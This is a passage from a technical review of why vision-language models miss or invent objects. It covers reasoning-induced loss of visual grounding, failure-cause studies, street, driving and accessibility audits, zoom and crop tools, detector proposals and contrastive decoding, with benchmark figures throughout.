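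*CityCube* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a street scene. The benchmark has 5,022 multiple-choice questions that require a model to combine several views of a city, taken from vehicles, drones and satellites. One question asked what was to the right of the camera's position in view 4. The correct answer was a paved area with a grid pattern, which could be seen in view 5. Seed 1.6, a model from ByteDance, wrote that the paved area "is not visible" and chose a green shelter instead. Ruling out the paved area was logical given that false premise.

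The example does not prove that the false sentence caused the wrong answer. The model might already have been likely to choose the more conspicuous shelter, and then generated a sentence consistent with that choice. To test this, a researcher could replace the false sentence with "The paved area is visible in view 5" and let the model continue. If it still chose the shelter, the false sentence would not be the main cause.

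Experiments with false statements in the prompt support the idea that text can outweigh an image. In DO-Bench, models denied real objects more often when the question asserted that they were absent. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) paired street photographs with official-looking records that contradicted the correct answer, and the models' predictions usually moved towards the record. The researchers supplied these statements, so the results show how strongly a written premise can affect an answer, but not how often a model's own false statements lead it to a wrong one.

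### Losing the image during long reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested whether this weakens a model's use of the image. They interrupted three open reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak.

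The researchers then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. In many of the perception errors, Vision-R1 had given the correct answer at an earlier interruption. This suggests that longer reasoning led it to the wrong answer, but this is a loose measure, because a single correct answer at any interruption was enough to count. A model guessing independently among four options at ten interruptions would be right at least once 94% of the time.

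#### The visual anchor test

To measure perception during reasoning more directly, Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 write 20 short claims about each image, half of them true and half false. They did not give GPT-5 the question the tested model would have to answer, so that model could not easily judge the claims from its own reasoning. For a photograph of a bus, the claims included the true statement "The bus sits on a black flatbed trailer" and the false statement "Many bus windows are shattered".

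The researchers cut the reasoning off at a random point, called a visual anchor, added one of the claims and asked the model whether the claim was correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell toward 0.5, the level of random guessing, as the reasoning went on.

Half the claims are true, so a model that answers "yes" to every claim scores 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost access to the image. Long reasoning could have biased Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards one answer, or the sudden change of subject could have disrupted its answers.

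Other results fit the explanation that the image loses influence. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the share of Vision-R1's attention on the image fell to almost nothing. Showing the image again at four points during the reasoning sharply raised attention to it and made the final answers about 1.5% more accurate on average. Inserting sentences such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less.

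#### Training with visual anchors

The researchers turned the test into a training method called Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. VAPO adds a perception score from 20 anchors in each answer:

perception score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 × position of anchor k)

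Here sₖ is 1 if the model judges claim k correctly and 0 if it does not. The position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, so an anchor at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The full reward is

reward = accuracy + format + 0.1 × perception score

but the last term counts only if the final answer is correct. Without this condition, a model could earn a high perception score by writing hardly any reasoning.

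After training, the model's anchor scores stayed at around 0.9 from beginning to end. This is partly because it had practised the test itself, so its results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Average accuracy on six of them was 51.6% with ordinary GRPO and 56.0% with VAPO. In a smaller experiment, the same kind of claims raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points when they interrupted the reasoning, but by only 0.3 points when they were added as ordinary training questions.

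Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding the model simply for attending more to the image. This raised average accuracy by only 0.2 points over ordinary GRPO. A drop in attention may therefore be a symptom of the problem, and increasing attention does not ensure that a model uses what the image contains.

### When reasoning corrects perception

Long reasoning can also help a model interpret an image. On the French streets, written reasoning improved Qwen2.5-VL-32B's estimates of length but not its counts.

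Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar division in *LENS*. They collected about 3,400 recent photographs of everyday places, including streets and stations, and wrote both perception and reasoning questions for the same images. The table compares the reasoning model QVQ-Max with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Task | QVQ-Max (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 50.0 | 59.8 |
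| Reading text in a region | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| Spatial relationships | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Inference using outside knowledge | 58.9 | 54.8 |

QVQ-Max was worse at counting and reading but better at questions that combine the scene with outside knowledge. Such knowledge can fill some gaps in perception. A model that cannot read a shop sign may still identify a bakery from the bread in the window, but it cannot use outside knowledge to work out how many cyclists are hidden behind a bus.

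Yao and colleagues also had a model invent several expert roles, answer as each one and combine the answers. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the knowledge questions from 39.8% to 43.2% without new visual information.

On the city questions in *CityCube*, the effect of reasoning varied between models. The reasoning version of GLM-4.1V-9B scored 44.9%, compared with 42.6% for the base version. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B scored lower than their non-reasoning versions (39.7% compared with 43.1% for Qwen, and 36.0% compared with 39.7% for Kimi). The versions also differ in training and answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

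*Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested newer models at several levels of reasoning effort, and more effort generally helped. GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about whether an action is physically possible rose from 41% at medium effort to 56% at maximum effort. But its score on questions about what happened before the image was taken fell from 64% at high effort to 50% at the next level up. Each type has fewer than 50 questions on average, so a 14-point drop is only about seven questions.

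The largest gains came when models could examine the images again. Guo and colleagues ran 388 of the questions in Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model use software tools over many steps. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. Two OpenAI models improved by 4.9 and 7.5 points in Codex, where GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%.

Across the four combinations, the number of failures fell from 944 to 759. Failures from overlooking a decisive cue fell from 154 to 110, and failures from misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role fell from 181 to 147. Depth errors hardly changed, going from 102 to 101. They occur when a model treats two things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space, and enlarging a flat image does not add the missing depth. Some models also abandoned a correct first reading. Claude typically needed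 57 to 72 steps per question, which would be acceptable for a street audit but far too slow for an emergency stop.

### Seeing, knowing or reasoning

A wrong answer does not reveal which part of the chain failed. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, used follow-up questions to find out. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions that require both recognising something and knowing a fact about it, such as where an insect is native. For each question, they made up to three checks:

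1. Does the model recognise the subject? It has to answer "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong names. If it fails, the outcome is an unknown entity.
2. Does it answer the original question correctly? If so, the outcome is a success.
3. Does it answer correctly when the question names the subject? If so, the model had the fact but did not recall it from the image. If not, the outcome is an unknown fact.

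In one example, a model mistook Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and therefore placed it in Beijing. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but wrongly gave its native area as the East Coast of North America.

| Outcome | Plants and animals (%) | People, landmarks, logos and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Fact not recalled from the image | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
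| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

The ranges cover the four models. Missing knowledge was the most common problem, partly because Vo and colleagues chose questions that require specialised facts. The recognition check may also be too easy. A model could tell Mukden Palace from three random landmarks without being able to tell it from a similar palace, and its later error would count as missing knowledge.

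The researchers trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to predict the type of failure before each model answered. They then had GPT-5 apply a matching remedy, such as repairing the image, naming the subject or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain came from facts that GPT-5 supplied, so it reflects the help of a stronger model as well as the choice of remedy.

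Guo and colleagues obtained a very different distribution with questions that need no specialised knowledge. The best model in their main test, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images, it scored 6.6%, so the questions do depend on visual evidence. The researchers sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Group | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
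| Wrong object, person or role | Perception | 20 |
| Wrong facing direction | Perception | 12 |
| Wrong size or fit | Perception | 12 |
| Overlap in the image taken for alignment in space | Perception | 9 |
| Decisive visual cue missed | Inference about what is not shown | 21 |
| Other errors about what is not shown | Inference about what is not shown | 20 |
| Faulty logic | Reasoning | 5 |

The first four causes make up the 53% that Guo and colleagues attribute to perception. That share rises to 74% if overlooking a decisive cue counts as a perception error, and falls to 20% if only wrong identifications count. The low figure for faulty logic depends less on how perception errors are defined.

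The high share of perceptual errors is surprising because the researchers excluded questions that a close-up of the image would make obvious. But they also excluded questions that require calculation or professional training, so the models had fewer chances to make errors of logic and knowledge. The percentages in all these studies therefore depend on the choice of questions as well as on the models.

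*LENS* found that models that counted objects well also tended to identify relations between objects well, with a correlation of 0.73. Yao and colleagues interpret such patterns as evidence that perception supports reasoning. This is plausible, but larger models tend to be better at both, which would produce a correlation even if neither skill depended on the other. The evidence would be much stronger if a model failed the reasoning question mainly on the images in which it had also miscounted.

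A developer could adapt the checks by Vo and colleagues to street scenes. If a model wrongly recommends turning at the junction, the developer would add "A cyclist is approaching from the right" to the prompt and ask again. If the model now recommends waiting, it can reason correctly from that fact but had failed to extract it from the image or use it. If it still recommends turning, better detection alone will not help.

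### From a missed object to a driving action

To measure how a missed pedestrian affects driving, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the model's decisions move the car and so determine the next image. DriveBench and ObsDriveBench are open-loop tests, in which the model only comments on recorded images, so neither shows whether a perception error would have led to a collision.

Sensible advice in such tests is also weak evidence of good perception, since GPT-4o gave sensible advice even when the images were black. In the probability model, general advice to slow down raises m but does not change d.

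*Humanity's Sixth Sense* comes closer to testing the link between perception and action, with questions such as whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars. Misjudging size or fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether an action is possible, and mistaking which way something faced caused 42% of the failures to predict what would happen next. A model that reports a cyclist but reverses the direction of travel can therefore predict the wrong path, even though an object detection test would count the cyclist as found.

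Researchers could test this directly in a simulator by running the same CARLA scene twice, once normally and once with the pedestrian hidden from the model but still present on the road. The difference in braking would show how much the action depends on detecting that person. Adding a pedestrian only to the model's input would show how much needless braking an invented pedestrian causes. The speed and the position of the other cars would have to be the same across runs, since either can also make a car slow down.

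Even this test would not measure the accident rate of a driverless car. Cars in commercial service, such as Waymo's, also use lidar, radar and dedicated object detectors, so they can detect a pedestrian that a VLM misses. If a VLM misses 20% of pedestrians and a lidar-based detector independently misses 5%, together they miss 1%. If the VLM also misses everyone the detector misses, together they miss 5%. Such shared errors can occur when a parked van hides a child from every sensor.

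A car that brakes when either system reports a pedestrian misses fewer pedestrians but has more false alarms than one that waits for both to agree. Relying on the VLM's stated confidence to settle disagreements would be risky, since a model's confidence can stay high when glare has made it less accurate.

### From missed objects to urban statistics

A city may use a street audit to decide where to send an inspector or which pavement to repair. It usually has time to check a result, but if it trusts its map, it will not inspect a problem that the map does not show.

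Tan tested three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, on 300 photographs of roads in Beijing. The models detected 4.8% to 23.7% of the labelled damage. A repair crew that relied on their reports would miss at least three quarters of the damage. Stronger models might do better, although they also had difficulty with WildRoadBench's drone images.

Plain accuracy would make this failure hard to see, because always answering "no damage" is right for 75.3% of these images. Tan therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of damaged cases and the share of undamaged cases that a model gets right. Always answering "no damage" scores 50% on this measure, and the three models scored between 50.4% and 54.7%. Predictions based only on labels from nearby photographs scored 72.3%.

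Existing data also matched or beat the images for kerb ramps, population and house prices. The existing data on kerb ramps in Seattle came from the city's own register. Images were more useful for identifying a building's type and function and for counting the floors of low buildings. Their advantage in counting floors grew by 5.7 percentage points each time the distance to the nearest building with a known floor count doubled. Photographs therefore help a city most when the feature is visible and the city has few records of it.

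#### When a model's label becomes the reference

A perception error can also enter a dataset that other researchers treat as ground truth. OpenFACADES is a public collection of building photographs with labels written by a VLM. When the model labelled the number of floors, it received the photograph together with the floor count from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit.

Tan found that these labels agreed better with the reference values for tall buildings than for low ones. When models received only the photographs, the pattern was the opposite, because the top of a tall building is often outside the picture. For tall buildings, the model most likely copied the original labels largely from the map. Those labels may well be correct, but they are not independent evidence that either the map or the model is right. If the map gives the wrong number of floors, the model can copy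 the error, and the two will still agree.

#### Wheelchair access

*Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?* (Wang, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accessibility ratings with the movement of a wheelchair at 407 places on the University of Florida campus. A researcher pushed a participant in a manual wheelchair while a smartphone recorded the wheelchair's position. The models rated Google Street View images of the same places from 10 (very poor access) to 50 (excellent). If the ratings reflect real obstacles, places where the wheelchair spent more time should receive lower scores.

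InternVL3-78B's ratings correlated at −0.40 with the time spent at each place. Adding accessibility standards and expert advice to the prompt strengthened the correlation to −0.54. GPT-4.1 reached −0.46 with the same help, while the small InternVL3-2B reached only −0.13. At −0.54, a linear relationship with the ratings accounts for about 29% of the variation in time (0.54²).

The ratings were much better at finding the worst places. All 20 places that InternVL3-78B rated lowest were among the 41 where the wheelchair had spent the most time. Twenty places chosen at random would have included about two of them. An accessibility office could use a list of the lowest-rated places to decide where to inspect first. But it could not assume that the other places were accessible, because 21 of the 41 were not on the list.

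In this method, an early miss can affect the final rating. The model first lists features such as kerb ramps and obstacles, and the software uses this list to look up guidance for the rating. If the model overlooks a broken ramp, it may not receive the guidance on ramps either. Splitting the task into ten smaller questions about each place still helped considerably, strengthening InternVL3-78B's correlation from −0.21 with a single question to −0.54.

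Wang and colleagues found that the ratings matched the wheelchair data less well where there were subtle surface defects, temporary obstructions or barriers visible only from certain angles. Ratings were higher where there were conspicuous features such as kerb ramps and crossings. A pavement with a good ramp and a deep crack could therefore receive a high score even though the crack stops the wheelchair.

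Time is an imperfect measure of access, because the wheelchair may have stopped at a traffic light, and a place it could not reach would not appear in the data. The participant was able-bodied and did not propel the wheelchair, so the recordings may not reflect the effort a slope or rough surface demands of someone who uses a wheelchair every day. The study supports using VLMs to choose places for inspection, but not to certify a route as accessible.

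## Reducing misses by looking closer: crops, zoom and detectors

Better reasoning cannot recover a pedestrian who is absent from the model's visual tokens, but a closer look at the image sometimes can, because the image file often contains more detail than the model received.

### One zoom, step by step

*DeepEyes* (2025) describes a loop that many later models use in some form. Suppose a user sends a nuScenes photograph showing a pedestrian 50 metres away and asks whether anyone is on the crossing ahead.

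1. The model receives the whole photograph, which the software first shrinks if it is too large.
2. After a step of reasoning, the model writes either an answer or a request to zoom. In Qwen3-VL, according to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), a request contains a label for the region, the coordinates of a box and the number of the image.
3. Software cuts out the box, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as another image.
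4. The model continues with both images, and either answers or zooms again.

The benefit depends on which file the software crops. The table shows the pedestrian's height in four files. The Street View image is 640 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view.

| Source of the crop | Height in the file (pixels) | Height after fourfold enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Copy shrunk to 448 pixels wide | 12 | 48 |
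| nuScenes original, 1,600 pixels wide | 43 | 172 |
| Same view from a 4K camera | 103 | 413 |
| Street View image | 11 | 44 |

Enlarging a crop adds pixels but no new detail, so the middle column shows how much detail is available. Cropping the original helps a lot if the model first received the 448-pixel copy. A model that works at native resolution already had all 43 pixels of the pedestrian's height, but it can still benefit because the enlarged crop spreads them over more tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the pedestrian grows from 1.3 tokens tall to 5.4.

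The person is only 11 pixels tall in the Street View file, but a user can download the same scene with a narrower field of view, which takes more detail from the underlying panorama. Zooming can't recover a person the camera never resolved. A pedestrian 400 metres away is only about 5 pixels tall in the original nuScenes image, and enlarging it produces a larger blur. Software that sharpens the image may invent the missing detail. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and an image generator brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked plausible but showed five pins instead of four.

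Enlarging a crop uses far fewer tokens than enlarging the whole photograph. For Qwen3-VL, the nuScenes photograph takes about 1,400 tokens, and a 200 × 200 pixel crop enlarged to 800 × 800 adds 625. Enlarging the whole photograph by the same factor would take 22,500.

### Guided search

In 2023, most models could not request a crop. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V**, added a search system to a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaVA. The model first lists the objects it needs to answer the question but cannot make out in the whole image. The system then tries to locate each one directly. If its confidence is too low, it calculates a heat map of promising regions, and if nothing stands out, it prompts the language model for the object's most likely location. It then divides the image, usually into quarters, and searches the most promising part first, repeating this until it finds the object or the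 pieces become too small.

Wu and Xie tested the system on 191 images averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, with questions about the colour, material or relative positions of small objects. It answered 75.4% correctly, compared with 45.0% for a similar model without search, 55.0% for GPT-4V and 99.0% for people. Replacing the search with either of two object detectors reduced accuracy to 62% to 63%.

The search took an average of 6.0 seconds per object on a data-centre graphics processor. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 83 metres, far enough to pass a pedestrian before the search finds them. Checking likely places first shortened successful searches to an average of 4.65 steps, from 6.62 with the best fixed or random order. But the system would be late to look for a pedestrian on a motorway, because pedestrians are unlikely there.

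A failed search can also do harm. When the system doesn't find an object, it adds a statement to the model's input that the object does not exist in the image. If the search only missed the object, the model then reasons from a false premise. This could happen, for example, when a pedestrian is on the border between two quarters of the image and is cut in half.

### Cropping by the model's own attention

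Zhang and colleagues found that models attend to the right region even when they answer incorrectly, so they used that attention to choose a crop, which requires no training. Some image patches attract attention whatever the question is, so they divide each patch's attention for the user's question by its attention for a request to describe the image. They crop the area with the highest ratios and give it to the model together with the whole image.

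On Wu and Xie's test, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%. Most of this gain depended on an extra step, dividing each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and calculating attention separately for each. Without that step, accuracy reached only 47.6%, probably because attention can help locate a blurred object but not one that disappeared during resizing.

The method added about 1.2 seconds per question on a GPU and 14 seconds on a CPU. It also helped little with counting and spatial relations, because it selects only one region, which would seldom include all of the relevant objects, such as twelve pedestrians. *ActiveScope* (2026) presents a method that looks for several regions instead.

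### Models trained to zoom

Newer models learn to choose crops through reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of correct answers on Wu and Xie's test, usually called V*.

| Model | Year | Aid | V* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | none | 55.0 |
| Wu and Xie's system | 2023 | guided search | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | none stated | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | none stated | 88.0 |
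| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | none stated | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2025 | zoom | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, further trained | 2026 | zoom | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | none stated | 91.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | code | 95.8 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Two papers from November 2026 report scores of 53.9%, 71.2% and 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before further training.

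*Learning Where to Look* attributes about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on V* (about 17 of 23) to cropping the wrong region. Zhang and colleagues had instead blamed poor perception of detail. Both can be true, since a zoom tool corrects many errors of detail, so most of the remaining errors are in locating the object.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct bad crops because it rewards the final answer. A model that crops the wrong place but guesses correctly still receives the reward. *Learning Where to Look* therefore has the model try several crops from the same point in its reasoning. A second model judges whether each crop contains enough evidence, and training uses those judgments to adjust the choice of region. With the same training data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.1% on V* when trained with answer rewards and 92.7% with the new method, a difference of five questions. On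 HR-Bench 8K, a test with much larger images, the scores were 77.8% and 80.8%, respectively.

Even with the better training, the model correctly answered 93.0% of HR-Bench 8K's questions about single objects but only 68.5% of those involving several. Training may partly replace the need to zoom when answering. ZwZ-8B, which was trained on enlarged regions but answers from a single view, scored 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K.

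#### Zooming without using the crop

A model can zoom in on part of an image without using the crop in its answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, three models that had learned to zoom. All three zoomed on more than 94% of questions, but the zoom tool raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

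The researchers then replaced each model's first crop with one that certainly contained the object in question or one that certainly did not.

| Model | Reported an absent object (%) | Denied a visible object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |

DeepEyes reported the object in almost every crop, regardless of what the crop showed. So if the model zooms in on a crossing and then reports a pedestrian, an inspector should check the crop before accepting it as evidence.

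When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the rate at which it reported absent objects also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that too many training questions could be answered without zooming, so the model never had to learn to use the crops. To train their own model, FaithTwI, they repeatedly selected questions that the current version answered better with the correct crop. They also included images with the evidence hidden, where the correct response was to say that the question could not be answered.

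FaithTwI raised the accuracy of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5% to 90.1% on the V* benchmark. But when it chose the crops itself, it still reported seeing the object in 18.2% of the crops that did not contain the object. These crops may be harder to judge than random ones because they are more likely to contain something similar.

#### Current commercial models

Zhu (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, an early commercial model with a zoom tool, searched inefficiently and often selected inaccurate regions. Tools are more useful to newer models. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved counting by GPT-6 Astra, which marks each object and then counts the marks. In their comparisons on counting and reading text, tools raised the cost by only 4% to 20%. More reasoning could cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for a small improvement.

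### When nothing prompts a closer look

The questions in V* name the object to look for. In driver assistance, the question might be whether it is safe to turn, with no mention of the cyclist who makes it unsafe. If the cyclist is not visible in the model's first view, the model has no cue from the image or the question to zoom in on the right place.

One solution is to examine every part of the image. Covering the nuScenes photograph with 200 × 200 pixel crops takes 40 of them, or 25,000 tokens after fourfold enlargement. However, if the model invents a pedestrian in 1% of empty crops, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 33% of empty streets. A single row of eight crops along the horizon would use 5,000 tokens and reduce that figure to 8%. It would cover distant pedestrians on a level road but could miss someone on a steep hill.

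The strongest models still have difficulty choosing where to look. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explore three-dimensional scenes to answer spatial questions. The best commercial models matched people when given the views along a well-chosen route, so they had more trouble collecting the evidence than reasoning about it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra did best when the models were given the views, but Claude Opus did best when they had to find the views themselves.

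### ActiveVision: tasks that need repeated looking

One crop is not enough to follow a tangled rope from end to end or to count 20 similar patches spread over a cloth. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 17 such tasks with five images each. A program drew each puzzle, so the answer was known, and an image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph.

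In the main test, published in July 2026, models could reason at length but could not use tools. In a second test, they worked in Codex or Claude Code, where they could write image-processing programs and inspect the results.

| | Correct (%) | Minutes per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.1 | 0.6 | |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 10.6 | | |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 3.5 | | |
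| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 2.4 | | |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 37.6 | 12.5 | $2.74 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 50.6 | 13.9 | $7.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 24.7 | 14.7 | $4.23 |

An answer counts only if it is exactly right, so counting 19 objects instead of 20 scores zero, and GPT-5.5's low scores do not mean that it overlooks nine tenths of what is in an image. But models did undercount, and they left out a larger share when there were more objects. One would expect the same on a crowded street. When they compared two similar pictures, they usually reported no difference, missing between 73% and 100% of the real differences.

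More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost. Tools helped most when a program could cut out a shape and measure it, and least when the task was to follow a line. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the resulting route although the error was visible in the picture it had just produced. A model with weak perception therefore also has trouble checking its tools' output.

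GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than the models in this test. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting and 86.1% on fine visual distinctions, compared with 69.6% and 70.0% for Claude Fable 5, which suggests some progress. GPT-6 Astra would probably beat Fable 5 on ActiveVision too, but the tasks are too different to predict the margin.

### Letting a detector propose where to look

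An object detector can identify where to zoom in without needing a question, because it scans the whole photograph for every class it can detect. With a low confidence threshold, it also proposes doubtful objects, and the VLM can then check an enlarged crop of each one.

This can take much less computation than examining every part of the image. A 64 × 64 pixel crop is large enough for the pedestrian at 50 metres. Enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, it takes 64 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so 20 proposals use about 1,300 tokens, slightly less than the original photograph. The detector adds its own computation.

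#### Where selection fails

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, studied the related task of finding the one object that a phrase describes, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". The detector Grounding DINO proposed 300 boxes per image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processed the image and the phrase, and a small trained network, the selector, used the model's internal vectors to choose one of these boxes. For comparison, the VLM also generated box coordinates directly. In the table, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

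| Test | Correct box among the proposals (%) | Selector correct (%) | VLM's own box correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg | 99.8 | 88.5 | 86.6 |
| Ref-L4, COCO images | 99.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Ref-L4, other images | 88.6 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
| RefBench-PRO | 88.4 | 31.3 | 66.2 |

The selector did well on RefCOCOg, whose training examples it had learned from. On the other images in Ref-L4, most objects were outside COCO's 80 classes. The detector still proposed a correct box for 88.6% of them, but the selector chose correctly in only about 32% of those cases (28.0 / 88.6).

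When Ma and colleagues gave the detector the names of 365 classes, it proposed a correct box for 95% of the objects outside COCO's classes, but a simpler version of the selector still found only 27% of them, up from 17%. Training that version on half of the new examples raised its accuracy on the other half from 24% to 47%. A city that wants to find kerb ramps this way may therefore have to train the selector on them as well as add them to the detector's list of classes.

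On RefCOCOg, where the object classes were familiar, the simpler selector ranked the correct box first for 79% of phrases and among the top five for 96%. It made more errors when the image contained several objects of the same class, as street images normally do with pedestrians.

Having the VLM judge the candidates did not help at first. It chose correctly in 58.7% of cases when the top five were shown as numbered marks on the image, and in 73.5% when it answered a separate true-or-false question about each box. The simpler selector alone was correct in 78.7%. After training to choose from a list of box coordinates, the VLM reached 87.8%, about as good as a VLM with the same amount of training in writing its own boxes (87.1%).

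The main advantage of proposals in this study was speed. The whole system took 41% of the time the VLM needed to write coordinates, and 23% when several requests shared one detector pass. When the described object might be absent, the VLM's yes/no answer was more reliable on public tests than a small network trained to reject requests for absent objects.

#### What the detector misses

The high share of correct boxes among the proposals may not carry over to distant pedestrians. RefCOCOg contains objects that people chose to describe in everyday photographs, and the detector had trained on related data. The VLM evaluates only what the detector proposes, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the detector's.

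A separate detector may no longer improve accuracy for some models. In Rasheed and colleagues' detection test, GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 89.1% and Qwen 3.8-Max 87.0%, compared with 78.4% for Rex-Omni, a specialised detection model. Claude Fable 5 reached only 31.1%, so a detector's boxes could help it more.

A developer can use the detector's proposals as additional regions for the VLM to check, while still letting it report anything else in the photograph, so that the detector doesn't limit which objects can be reported. The answer can then include a kerb ramp even if the detector has no category for it, but it can also include a fire hydrant that the VLM has invented.

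## Reducing hallucination by changing decoding and checking the output

A developer can try to remove the invented fire hydrant from the junction description without changing the model's weights. Some methods change decoding, the step that turns the model's scores for possible next words into text. Others check each object mentioned in the finished description and delete those that don't seem to be in the image.

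### Contrastive decoding

Before it writes a word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, also called a logit. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a method, VCD, that calculates these scores twice, once with the real image and once with a copy full of random noise. The noise hides most of the visual evidence, so a word that still scores highly probably owes its score to the language prior. VCD combines the two scores:

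new score = (1 + a) × score with the real image − a × score with the noised image

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and researchers commonly use 1. In this invented example, the correction reverses the order of two words:

| Word | Real image | Noised image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hydrant | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 |
| car | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1 |

If the model chose only between these two words, the probability of "hydrant" would fall from 55% to 27%. But if the model barely detects a distant cyclist, "cyclist" could have the same scores as "hydrant", and "car" would then become more likely than "cyclist" even though the cyclist is real.

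In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) show how faint visual evidence and expectation combine. When they shrank a car in a picture but kept a person the same size, the model's score for "car" fell roughly in proportion to the car's area. Changing the opening of the prompt from "In this picture" to "On the road" raised the score sharply, even with a blank image. Subtracting the blank-image score can remove that boost, but cannot restore the detail lost when the car shrank.

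Other contrastive methods weaken the second calculation in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative visual tokens.

The subtraction can also give nonsense words high scores. A word that scores −5 with the real image and −14 with the noised one would end at 4, ahead of "car". VCD therefore has a plausibility cut-off, which excludes every word whose probability with the real image is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the most probable word's. The nonsense word is excluded because it has about a thousandth of the probability of "hydrant".

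OPERA, another method from 2023, works on attention instead. Models sometimes rely heavily on a few tokens that summarise the text so far. OPERA penalises this pattern and can go back and choose different words. In tests by Ma and colleagues on adversarial yes/no questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% but lowered InstructBLIP's from 74.7% to 71.5%.

### What remains against a fair baseline

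The original VCD paper reported large gains, such as a rise in InstructBLIP's accuracy from 70.6% to 75.1% on one set of adversarial questions. Such gains depend on how the model's words are selected without VCD. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable word, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities and so sometimes produces a low-probability answer.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether an image contained a mobile phone. The model assigned a probability of 91.2% to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes". With sampling, it would be wrong in 8.8% of attempts. The plausibility cut-off excludes any answer below 9.1%, a tenth of 91.2%, which removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding gives the same result without a noised image.

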